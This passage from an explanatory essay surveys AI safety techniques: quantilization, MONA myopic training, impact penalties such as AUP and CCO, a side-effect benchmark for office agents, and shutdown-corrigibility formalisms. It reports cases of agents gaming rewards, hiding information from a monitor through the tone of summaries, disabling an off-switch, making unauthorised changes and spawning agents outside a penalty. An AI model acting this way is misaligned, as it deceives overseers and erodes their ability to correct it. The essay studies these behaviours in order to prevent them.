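E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = E_D[c] / q

where Q is the quantilizer's distribution. The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the reference behaviour. If clerks would choose something disastrous once in 1,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most once in 100, and one with q = 0.01 at most once in ten. At q = 0.001 the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. Nobody has to know which actions are disastrous, and this is the main attraction of the idea. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost can achieve a higher expected score.

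### When imitation is safer

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true value of an action as U + I, where U is the score the designer wrote down and I is everything the designer left out. If I is never positive and the clerks' average hidden loss is at most k, the quantilizer's true value is at least

E_Q[U] − k/q

Plain imitation guarantees E_D[U] − k. With q = 0.1, quantilizing gives a better guarantee only if it improves the measured score by more than 9k. If clerks lose €5 per decision in ways the score doesn't record, the agent's score has to improve by more than €45 per decision.

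The guarantee disappears if hidden effects can be good as well as bad, with no limit on either. Suppose half the clerks phone suppliers about changed bank details, which prevents a lot of fraud but slows payments. An agent that ranks actions by speed alone may drop the calls, and the clerks' average record gives no limit on the resulting loss. In this case only imitation has a guarantee. If hidden losses have a known limit but hidden benefits don't, either imitation or full optimisation gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

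Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with misleading scores. In one, a walking robot earned points for leaning forward, so an ordinary reinforcement learner (a program that learns which actions earn reward) leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball player could trap the ball between two bumpers and score forever. The quantilizers beat the ordinary learners in all three environments. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer also did much better than imitation on the walking task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee, so the theory did not predict the results well. Carey notes that the programs had only samples of the human behaviour and could only approximate a true quantilizer.

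### From one choice to many

The factor 1/q applies to one choice. It stays at 1/q if the agent chooses once among complete plans for a week-long task, but if the agent chooses again at every step, a sequence of T actions can become up to (1/q)^T times as likely as before. For q = 0.1 and ten steps, that is a factor of ten billion.

Suppose a disaster requires ten particular decisions in a row. A clerk makes each of them with probability 10%, so the sequence has a probability of 1 in 10 billion. But each decision saves time and ranks in the top 10% at its step. An agent that quantilizes step by step with q = 0.1 makes all ten and causes the disaster with certainty. An agent that quantilizes over whole plans with the same q causes it with probability at most 1 in a billion.

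The last column of the table gives the value of q at each step that would keep the overall factor at 10.

| Steps | Largest overall factor with q = 0.1 at each step | q per step for an overall factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.79 |
| 120 | 10¹²⁰ | 0.98 |
| 10,080 | 10¹⁰⁰⁸⁰ | 0.9998 |

If the agent made one call a minute for a week, it could discard only about the worst 0.02% of options at each step, so at any one step it would be practically indistinguishable from an imitator.

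These large factors are worst cases. They arise when early actions make later ones more dangerous, which is common on long tasks. If the cost of each step depends only on the action taken there, the total expected cost stays within 1/q times the reference. For example, overpaying one invoice may not affect the next.

Choosing among whole plans avoids the multiplication but is harder to do. The agent needs a believable model of entire working weeks and has to predict each week's score. Each plan also has to include responses to surprises, because the agent can't choose again when one happens. The guarantee still depends on the clerk's own risk, which grows with the length of the task. If a clerk has a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a month, the agent's chance is at most 10% with q = 0.1. Another option is to limit how much more often the agent reaches any particular state than a clerk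 would, but calculating this requires a model of how actions change the state.

### Where does the reference behaviour come from?

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, then asks where trusted distributions come from. One answer is to train a model on human behaviour. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether this gains much, because a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation, since an agent has to generate and score about 1,000 options on average to find one in the top 0.1%.

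A quantilizer can also make people's rare bad habits more common. A risk of 1 in a million may be acceptable in a clerk, but with q = 0.001 it can become 1 in 1,000. MIRI answered the worry that a quantilizer might build a maximiser by arguing that such delegation would be bizarre under the reference distribution. That was reasonable in 2015, but today a clerk might well start another AI agent to finish a boring job. If 2% of clerks would do so, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may do it 20% of the time.

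*When to use quantilization* adds that everything important must be reflected in either the score or people's own behaviour. For a fully general autonomous task, it recommends assuming that hidden effects, good or bad, have no limit, which leaves imitation as the only method with a guarantee. Clerks have also never worked at the speed of an agent that makes thousands of calls a week, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to what is safe for it.

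Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects general limits on how strongly an agent optimises because they would make the agent worse at everything, including the parts of its work that are safe.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) limits novelty instead. Its agent usually follows an optimising policy, but that policy isn't allowed to act when the expected value of the situation falls below a threshold. The paper proves that, if one parameter is set large enough, the optimising policy will never be the first to take an action of any given simple kind. For the invoice agent, one such kind might be "pay into an account in another country". The constant in the theorem doesn't depend on how long the agent has been running, which is an advantage over step-by-step quantilizing. But the result doesn't protect against harmful actions that resemble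 earlier ones, such as paying another inflated invoice from Brandt.

### Training an agent to look one step ahead

Another approach changes what an agent learns to plan for. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses its action at step i to maximise the reward at that step plus the expected rewards at all later steps:

rᵢ + E[rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T]

An agent trained to maximise total reward over time can learn to take an action that is useless now because it leads to reward later. Good planning requires this, but it also allows *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent combines several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. *Myopic* training removes later rewards from the objective, so each action depends only on its immediate reward.

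An agent trained in this way might never do anything that pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore add a second reward. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, estimates how useful each action will be for the rest of the task. The agent then maximises

rᵢ(immediate) + rᵢ(approval)

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Its foresight comes from the overseer's judgement, not from trying out long strategies to see which ones get the most reward.

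Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what agents have an incentive to control. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could earn more reward by setting it directly. At step i, an ordinary learner has an incentive to control the current state and reward and all later ones, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore has no reason to prepare a trick that will earn reward at step i + 5, but it does have a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action.

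### What MONA prevented

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods in each. The first two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model, on two-step tasks.

In one experiment, an agent wrote test cases for a programming problem, then code that had to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it got a lower score in training but did better on thorough tests it had never seen. Both agents tried the cheating strategy during training, but MONA didn't reinforce it.

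In the loan application experiment, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's as needing "careful consideration". A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

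In a simple simulated grid, an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one block, but the agent could push one block in front of the camera and then score twice. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, and the MONA agent did not. Farquhar and colleagues also varied how far ahead the agent planned and how accurate the approval was. With poor approval, an agent that planned only one step ahead often failed and needed a somewhat longer horizon, but at still longer horizons it began to cheat.

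Approval has to depend on whether an action looks sensible to the overseer, not on what happens after it. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of a model finish the task and used the actual result as the approval. The agent soon learned to pass nationality to that model through the tone of its summaries.

This makes MONA less powerful as well as safer. It discourages harmful strategies that people can't understand, but also brilliant ones, such as the 37th move in one of AlphaGo's 2016 games against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake at the time. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is more favourable to MONA than to general limits on optimisation, because short-horizon training need not reduce performance on short tasks. It cites the same coding experiment as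 evidence. The results are encouraging, but the experiment used a small model and had only two steps, which is very far from a week of work.

### Can short-sighted steps carry out a long plan?

MONA limits what training rewards, but not how long the finished agent can run or pursue a goal. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to language models, which learn to predict one word at a time but can write coherent paragraphs. They say that MONA doesn't guarantee an agent will never carry out a multi-step hack. If developers give a model a "character" with its own goals, the model may pursue strategies that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

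This can happen through an agent's notes. Suppose the invoice agent writes on Monday that Brandt's invoices always take priority. On Tuesday and every later day, paying Brandt first is a sensible way to follow the notes. Under MONA, the agent received no reward on Monday for what Brandt would receive on Friday. But the note could have come from a mistake, a planted instruction or a habit from earlier training, and the agent would still follow it.

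Approving actions one at a time can also miss harm that accumulates across them. An overseer who sees each payment separately may approve all forty of the €500 payments that empty the account. The overseer therefore needs to see the running total and enough of the history to recognise a bad pattern. This gets harder as the task grows, particularly if the overseer sees only the agent's own summary of the history.

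A single step can also do damage. In the coding task, an agent could skip the planning and write code that lists the expected answers. MONA does not prevent this, because the agent gets the reward immediately. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately, since a thousand-line script written in one step could contain a long plan.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes limiting persistence more directly, by measuring and adjusting a model's internal activity so that it gives up its goals more easily or asks for help more often. Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested this. The method could make an agent less likely to pursue a harmful plan for weeks, but also more likely to give up halfway through a payment run.

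## Can an agent's side effects be measured and limited?

Limits on an agent's budget, search or foresight apply no matter what the agent changes. An *impact measure* is a number representing how much an action changes the world, or how much it changes what an agent can still achieve in it. Designers subtract this number from the agent's reward, hoping the agent will avoid damage that nobody thought to forbid.

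### Why a list of forbidden effects is never complete

Suppose the firm asks its agent to free up space on the company server. The agent should not delete tax records, signed contracts or backups, and it should not stop a colleague's overnight job because the job is using a large file. Few people would think to write all this down. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) relates this difficulty to the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A full description of an action has to include the endless list of things the action leaves unchanged.

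Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, add that the list of prohibitions must grow with the AI's power. A weak system needs few because it can't do much, but a powerful one needs a rule against killing people, then one against imprisoning them, then others about happiness and freedom. They would rather have the AI pursue its goal while changing little else.

Most impact measures fit one formula:

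total reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The *baseline* is the course of events used for comparison, often what would happen if the agent did nothing. The deviation d is the distance between the actual state and the baseline state, and the weight λ determines how large the penalty is for a given deviation. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains why a penalty can work better than a ban. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase, since the detour is short, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would prevent it from making the omelette, while a penalty of the right size would allow that and still protect the vase.

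### Describing the world with billions of facts

Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI the utility function

U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task, R is the impact and μ is the weight. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that a huge gain can't justify a huge impact. Their baseline is a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. To make that world possible, they suggest sending the "on" signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. X means that the signal arrives, and ¬X that it doesn't.

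Comparing the two worlds atom by atom would be useless, because any action eventually rearranges atoms everywhere. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe the world with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. If V is one complete set of values for these facts, then

R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

The AI estimates both probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the air pressure. Using probabilities also means that chaotic effects count for little. An AI that serves a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits might swing a close election, but if it had no way to predict this, the probabilities hardly change.

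This formula can miss large changes because, with billions of facts, every complete set of values is extremely unlikely. Suppose a million sets are equally likely without the AI, and a million entirely different sets are equally likely with it. The world has then changed completely, but R is only one in a million. Adding up the differences in probability would reveal the change, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the formula.

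### Counting what an agent can still do

*Relative reachability*, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, needs no list of facts. It starts from how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

reach(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reach is close to 1 for a short journey and 0 for an impossible one. If the agent is in state s and the baseline state is b, the deviation is the average loss of reach over all |S| states:

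d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(reach(b; y) − reach(s; y), 0)

Suppose an agent could reach 1,000 states after doing nothing, and distance doesn't matter (γ = 1). An action that puts 100 of them out of reach has a deviation of 0.1, and one that puts 900 out of reach has a deviation of 0.9. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. It gives both actions the maximum score of 1, so an agent that had already broken one vase would face no further penalty for breaking more.

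*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent several auxiliary goals besides its task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the score the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

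The auxiliary goals don't have to include what people really want. An action that ruins many goals will probably ruin the one people want too, so an agent that protects a varied set of goals also tends to protect goals nobody specified.

### A worked example

Suppose the server agent has two auxiliary goals: paying suppliers tomorrow and answering a tax audit. If it does nothing, it could achieve them with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, a total of 1.4. It can delete the old invoices, which is fast, or compress them, which is slow and delays tomorrow's payments slightly. The weight λ is 2.

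| Action | Task reward | Payments | Audit | Total change | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete (fast) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 − 2 × 0.5/1.4 ≈ 0.29 |
| Compress (slow) | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.7 − 2 × 0.05/1.4 ≈ 0.63 |

The agent compresses the files, although nobody told it that invoices matter in an audit. It makes the same choice for any weight λ between about 0.93 and 19.6.

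If compression instead damaged some files and left the audit score at 0.25, the agent would delete the invoices for any λ below 2.8 and do nothing for any λ above it, so no weight would make it choose compression. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers might lower the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, and that the next reduction could take it straight to dangerous behaviour.

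### Choosing the baseline

Researchers have mainly considered three baselines, and each gives the agent a different bad incentive.

| Baseline | Comparison state | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Prevent changes that other people make |
| Inaction from the start | The world if the agent had never acted | Undo useful work after the reward arrives |
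| Inaction at each step | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Ignore damage it has already set in motion |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the starting-state problem with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The agent takes a dish off the belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it would be an irreversible change. An agent managing a server, with the starting state as its baseline, might similarly stop coworkers from editing their own files.

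Turner and colleagues introduced the step-by-step baseline, and they also count gains in ability as impact. If an agent expects people to switch it off when it does nothing, disabling the switch would increase what it can achieve compared with the baseline. A measure that counts only losses would not count this. However, counting gains also discourages useful new abilities. Low impact is one part of some proposed utility functions for *corrigible* agents, which accept correction and shutdown.

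### The original experiments

Turner and colleagues tested these ideas in five tiny grid worlds. The AUP agent in the table had a perfect model of its environment and could plan nine steps ahead.

| Behaviour to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
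| Putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet from reaching a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass every test if it used their baseline and counted gains. The auxiliary goals were random, and five were enough in the crate test. A version of AUP that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

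In a 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reached similar conclusions in three grid worlds. Both relative reachability and attainable utility did well with the step-by-step baseline. However, the researchers chose each penalty weight based on the agent's performance on a score that included safety and was hidden from the agent. A firm has no such score for its server, so it would have to choose the weight with much less information.

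Later tests were harder. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) used a version of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so one disturbance can spread across the grid. Ordinary trained agents did their tasks well but caused large side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, and in its example the agent leaves the green cells intact. These experiments are good evidence that the basic idea can work, but they all took place in small artificial worlds.

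### When should an agent undo its own effects?

In Turner and colleagues' test, the vase falls off the belt and breaks if the agent does nothing. An intact vase is therefore a deviation from the outcome of inaction from the start, for as long as it stays intact. The agent collects its reward for rescuing the vase, then puts it back on the belt. The invoice agent could similarly pay an overdue supplier, collect its reward and recall the payment.

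The step-by-step baseline prevents this because the agent is penalized for each action only once. But it also removes the agent's incentive to undo effects that should be undone. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. The robot receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the robot gets no reward for closing the door.

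Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended going back to inaction from the start. To stop the agent from undoing its work, they suggested rewarding it in every state where the task is still complete, such as every moment the vase stays intact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found three problems with this:

- A reward large enough to protect the result may also lead the agent to ignore the result's side effects.
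- Many tasks, such as running a factory, are never complete.
- An agent that keeps earning rewards after it finishes has a reason to resist shutdown.

They suggested using a diagram of causes and effects to separate the consequences of the goal, which the agent should leave alone, from everything else, which it may undo. This requires a clear goal and a correct diagram.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider comparing the effects of the agent's actions with those of inaction over a limited period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door today but not to undo last month's work, which people may now rely on. This seems the most promising option for an agent that runs for weeks, though somebody would still have to choose the period.

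### Damage that comes later

A one-step comparison can badly underestimate an action's delayed effects. If the server agent schedules the archive to be deleted on Monday, every file is still there immediately afterwards. Turner and colleagues show the size of the problem in their off-switch test, where an auxiliary goal rewards the agent for staying on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch makes staying on worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. But if the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting is worth 249. The penalty is therefore based on a change of 1 instead of 250.

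Their solution is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing for several steps. This is compared with a simulation in which the agent does nothing throughout. The agent stays on in the first and gets switched off in the second. Nine steps were enough in the grid worlds. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 version covers all later steps but gives distant ones less weight. An agent that makes one call a minute would make about 3,900 calls between Friday afternoon and Monday morning. With γ at 0.996, all the steps from Monday onwards would together have less than a millionth of the total weight.

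Rollouts can also exaggerate harm. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps in the simulation can't prepare to land, because it does nothing after the jump. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next, but this makes the penalty depend on a prediction of the agent's behaviour.

### Agents that act outside the penalty

Relative reachability and AUP measure what a single agent can do. Naiff and Goel describe a loophole that Stuart Armstrong analysed in 2020. If the penalty discourages an agent from gaining abilities, the agent can create a second agent with those abilities and keep its own unchanged. The second agent must be outside the first one's control, because otherwise its abilities count as the first one's. Persuading a person to do the work could have the same effect.

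A measure that counts only losses doesn't have this loophole, but it doesn't discourage the agent from gaining power. A powerful agent may be able to do enormous damage without losing any of its own options.

Armstrong and Levinstein's measure avoids the problem because it counts a change in the world no matter who makes it. A more practical solution is also possible for language-model agents, because starting another agent usually takes a tool call. Software could block that call or make both agents share one penalty, much as agents share a budget under Agent Contracts. Neither would stop an agent from persuading a person to act for it.

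### When doing nothing is harmful

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues gave an example of how the step-by-step baseline can miss side effects. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so the baseline always includes a wrecked car, and an agent driving the car is not penalized for spilling coffee in it. In 2020 they argued that the baseline need only describe what happens by default, since an agent isn't responsible for outcomes it doesn't cause. That is reasonable for a robot that passes a conveyor belt, but much less so for an agent that is already driving a car.

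The same problem arises when an agent is halfway through moving a database. A better baseline would be to finish the current transfer and then stop. But an expert would have to write such a baseline for each task and show that it is safe. Lindner and colleagues describe this as an open problem for tasks that need continuous control.

### Many small steps

An agent can also do a lot of damage through many small-impact steps. Suppose the server agent has one auxiliary goal, answering a tax audit, with a score of 0.6. Each invoice it deletes earns a reward of 0.03 and reduces the audit score by 1% of its current value. With λ = 2, the penalty is 0.02, so the agent gains a net 0.01 from every deletion. The audit score falls to 0.18 after 120 deletions and to 0.004 after 500. The agent destroys almost the whole archive even though every deletion is penalized.

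Planning ahead doesn't help here, because many small net gains still add up to a net gain. A fixed weight penalizes impact but doesn't limit the total. The firm could add a limit, as it does for spending, and stop the agent when its total impact reaches that limit. But a payment provider can report how much the agent has spent, whereas the firm has only a world model's estimate of the agent's impact.

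Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a series of low-impact AIs may have a large combined effect. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but call this a patch because it doesn't rule out other problems.

### Which changes matter?

Even a perfect estimate of the amount of change doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. The penalty would also discourage it from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if doing so cost nothing.

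Auxiliary goals can include people's priorities, but somebody has to choose the goals well, which brings back part of the original problem. Naiff and Goel argue that this is still easier than describing everything people value. For example, people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it has a large impact.

They also worry that the agent, which estimates its impact with its own world model, could reduce the penalty by changing the model instead of its behaviour. Better knowledge can also cause problems, because an agent that can predict how its smallest actions will affect the weather may find that everything it does has a huge impact, and therefore do nothing.

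### How often do current agents do more than people ask?

Researchers have now measured side effects in language-model agents doing ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), published in October, gave 11 models 201 tasks with emails, calendars and support tickets. None of the requests was malicious. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorised, and a program counted any other change as "collateral damage":

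collateral damage = changes made − changes authorised

Listing what the agent may change, instead of what it must leave alone, avoids the frame problem. Such a list is practical in an office system, where every change is a recorded tool call on a known object, but it would be much harder to write for a robot in a kitchen.

Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In one task, the user wants a meeting moved to 11 o'clock, and sending new invitations to outside partners counts as damage. In another, the user wants "Alice's Q3 Plan email" forwarded, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject, so the agent should ask which one the user means.

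Ambiguous requests like this were the main problem. Agents acted without asking in 38.8% of those runs, although they had been instructed to ask. These requests also raise the 12.8% figure, because the benchmark sets no goal for them and so counts every such run as successful. When requests were clear, 4.1% of successful runs included unauthorised changes (95% interval 2.2% to 6.4%).

| Model | Achieved the goal | Made unauthorised changes |
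|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |

The table lists five of the 11 models. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 finished almost the same share of tasks, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes three times as often, so success rate is a poor measure of side effects. Damage was about twice as common when the objects were connected, as in a recurring meeting or a customer email linked to an internal ticket. About half of the damaging runs affected someone outside the organisation.

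In a test with three models, a stricter instruction to confirm actions reduced the damage by 52% to 71% but also lowered the share of goals achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points. That is a large drop, although many firms would accept it for emails to customers.

The benchmark measures whether the user authorised a change, not how much harm it did, and some of the unauthorised changes would bother nobody. In a blinded audit, three outside reviewers reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the program on 72 of them, but were divided on some others. The tasks were also short, at most 16 steps, and the models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5. Still, agents made unauthorised changes in an average of 8.4% of the benchmark tasks with clear requests. At that rate, an agent handling 100 such requests a week would make unauthorised changes in about eight of them, which people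 would have to find and correct.

### Adjusting the penalty after each violation

The early impact measures required designers to choose the weight λ in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) introduces Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), which adapts the AUP penalty to language models and adjusts λ while the agent works.

The agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U. A set of overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score the same actions and a cautious baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing. The penalty for action a is the total difference between the overseers' scores for a and for a₀:

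Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The system takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), observes the loss ℓ (1 for a violation, 0 for none) and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the violation rate the operator will accept and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, each violation raises λ by 0.095 and each clean step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen clean steps therefore cancel one violation, a rate of one violation in every 20 steps.

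The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. Above some threshold L, the penalty outweighs any advantage and the system always takes the baseline action, which by assumption causes no loss. The weight can therefore never exceed L + η, as long as it starts below that level. Since every violation pushes the weight up, there can't be too many. If λ₀ is the starting weight, then after T steps

average loss ≤ α + [(L − λ₀)/η + 1] / T

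This bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chooses, and it gets tighter as the task gets longer. With L = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the extra term is 11 percentage points after 100 steps and 0.11 percentage points after 10,080.

### Results on MACHIAVELLI

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers for different concerns, such as harm and honesty. The baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations, and only violations beyond that minimum counted. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*.

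| Method | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| CCO, target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| CCO, target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| CCO, target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates were close to the targets, and with a target of 15% the agent earned about as much as it did without a penalty. Overman and Bayati attribute the small excess over the 5% target to the short runs. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 identified the violations, so the system would neither correct nor report any that Sonnet missed.

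Oversight reduced performance more in a test on 300 programming problems. On about half of them, the researchers secretly gave instructions to include a security flaw in the most thorough of three coding attempts. CCO met its 5% target, accepting flawed code in 5.0% of cases, but solved only 14.3% of the problems. Always taking the quickest attempt solved 12.0%, and always taking the most thorough solved 29.0%, so CCO lost most of the benefit of the stronger attempts.

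The system also needs prompt feedback on each violation. In the experiment the researchers knew where the flaws were, but a firm might not discover one for months. Overman and Bayati prove that a delay of up to D steps adds D/T to the bound, so a week's delay leaves no useful guarantee for the first week. A violation that nobody ever discovers is worse, because the system counts the step as violation-free and lowers the penalty.

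### What an average rate permits

Over a week of 10,080 calls, an average rate of 1% allows about 100 violations. With the values of L and η above, the full bound is about 112. By contrast, a worst-case bound of 1% on the probability of harm means at least a 99% chance of no harm.

The average also includes steps that could never do harm. If 9,580 of the week's calls only read files, all 100 violations could fall among the other 500, a failure rate of one in five for the calls that could do harm. The violations could also occur in a row. In the published algorithm, the weight λ can drop below zero during a long clean period, and the agent could then commit many violations before λ recovers. In the programming test, Overman and Bayati kept λ at zero or above, which limits such bursts.

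CCO usually raises λ far enough only after violations have occurred. That may be tolerable when the violations are a hundred clumsy emails a week, but not when the agent deletes the customer database even once, because raising λ afterwards doesn't restore it. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with checks on individual actions.

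The firm must then decide which actions need the stricter checks. Impact measures could help even if they are too crude to use as penalties. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high impact score as a reason to ask a person. Under that rule, the server agent could compress files by itself but would need permission to delete the invoices. The agent would also need a limit on its total impact, or it could delete the invoices one at a time without asking.

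## Can it be proved that an agent will accept correction?

Requiring the server agent to ask before it deletes invoices works only if the agent accepts the answer. A capable agent might look for a way around the requirement or talk the person into saying yes. Some researchers therefore want to prove that an agent's goals give it no reason to resist correction.

Proving that an agent will follow human values as a whole looks hopeless, because nobody can write those values down. Accepting correction is a much smaller target, and an agent that accepts it can start with partly wrong goals, since people can stop it and fix them. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) cites his earlier result that alignment faces complexity barriers when the set of objectives grows too large, even for agents with unlimited computing power. He concludes that designers should choose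 a small set.

Even this target depends partly on what people want. Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user is resistance, but avoiding it by satisfying the user is not.

Nate Soares and colleagues set out the standard criteria for corrigibility in 2015. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists four: the agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. Nayebi uses a version that is easier to formalise:

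1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

This version has no duty to repair a broken button.

### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the *off-switch game* in 2017. An agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person who can approve the action or switch the agent off. Suppose the invoice agent is considering a payment into a changed account and thinks there is a 60% chance that the change is genuine. The payment is worth 10 to the firm if the change is genuine and costs the firm 20 if it isn't. On average, acting is worth −2, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6 if the clerk can tell which changes are genuine.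 In that case, an agent that cares only about the firm's welfare will wait.

This incentive disappears if the agent is confident and the clerk makes mistakes. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the change is genuine, and the clerk misjudges one case in ten. Acting is then worth 9.7 and waiting about 8.9, so the agent pays without asking. This is a serious weakness, because a wrongly confident agent is the kind that people need to stop.

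### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi instead rewards waiting directly. His agent has five utilities, and the weights α₁ to α₅ get smaller down the list:

| Weight | Utility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α₁ | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| α₂ | Access to the switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, negative if that changes |
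| α₃ | Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent tells people is true, −1 otherwise |
| α₄ | Low impact | Between −1 and 0, using a form of attainable utility preservation |
| α₅ | The task | Between −B and B |

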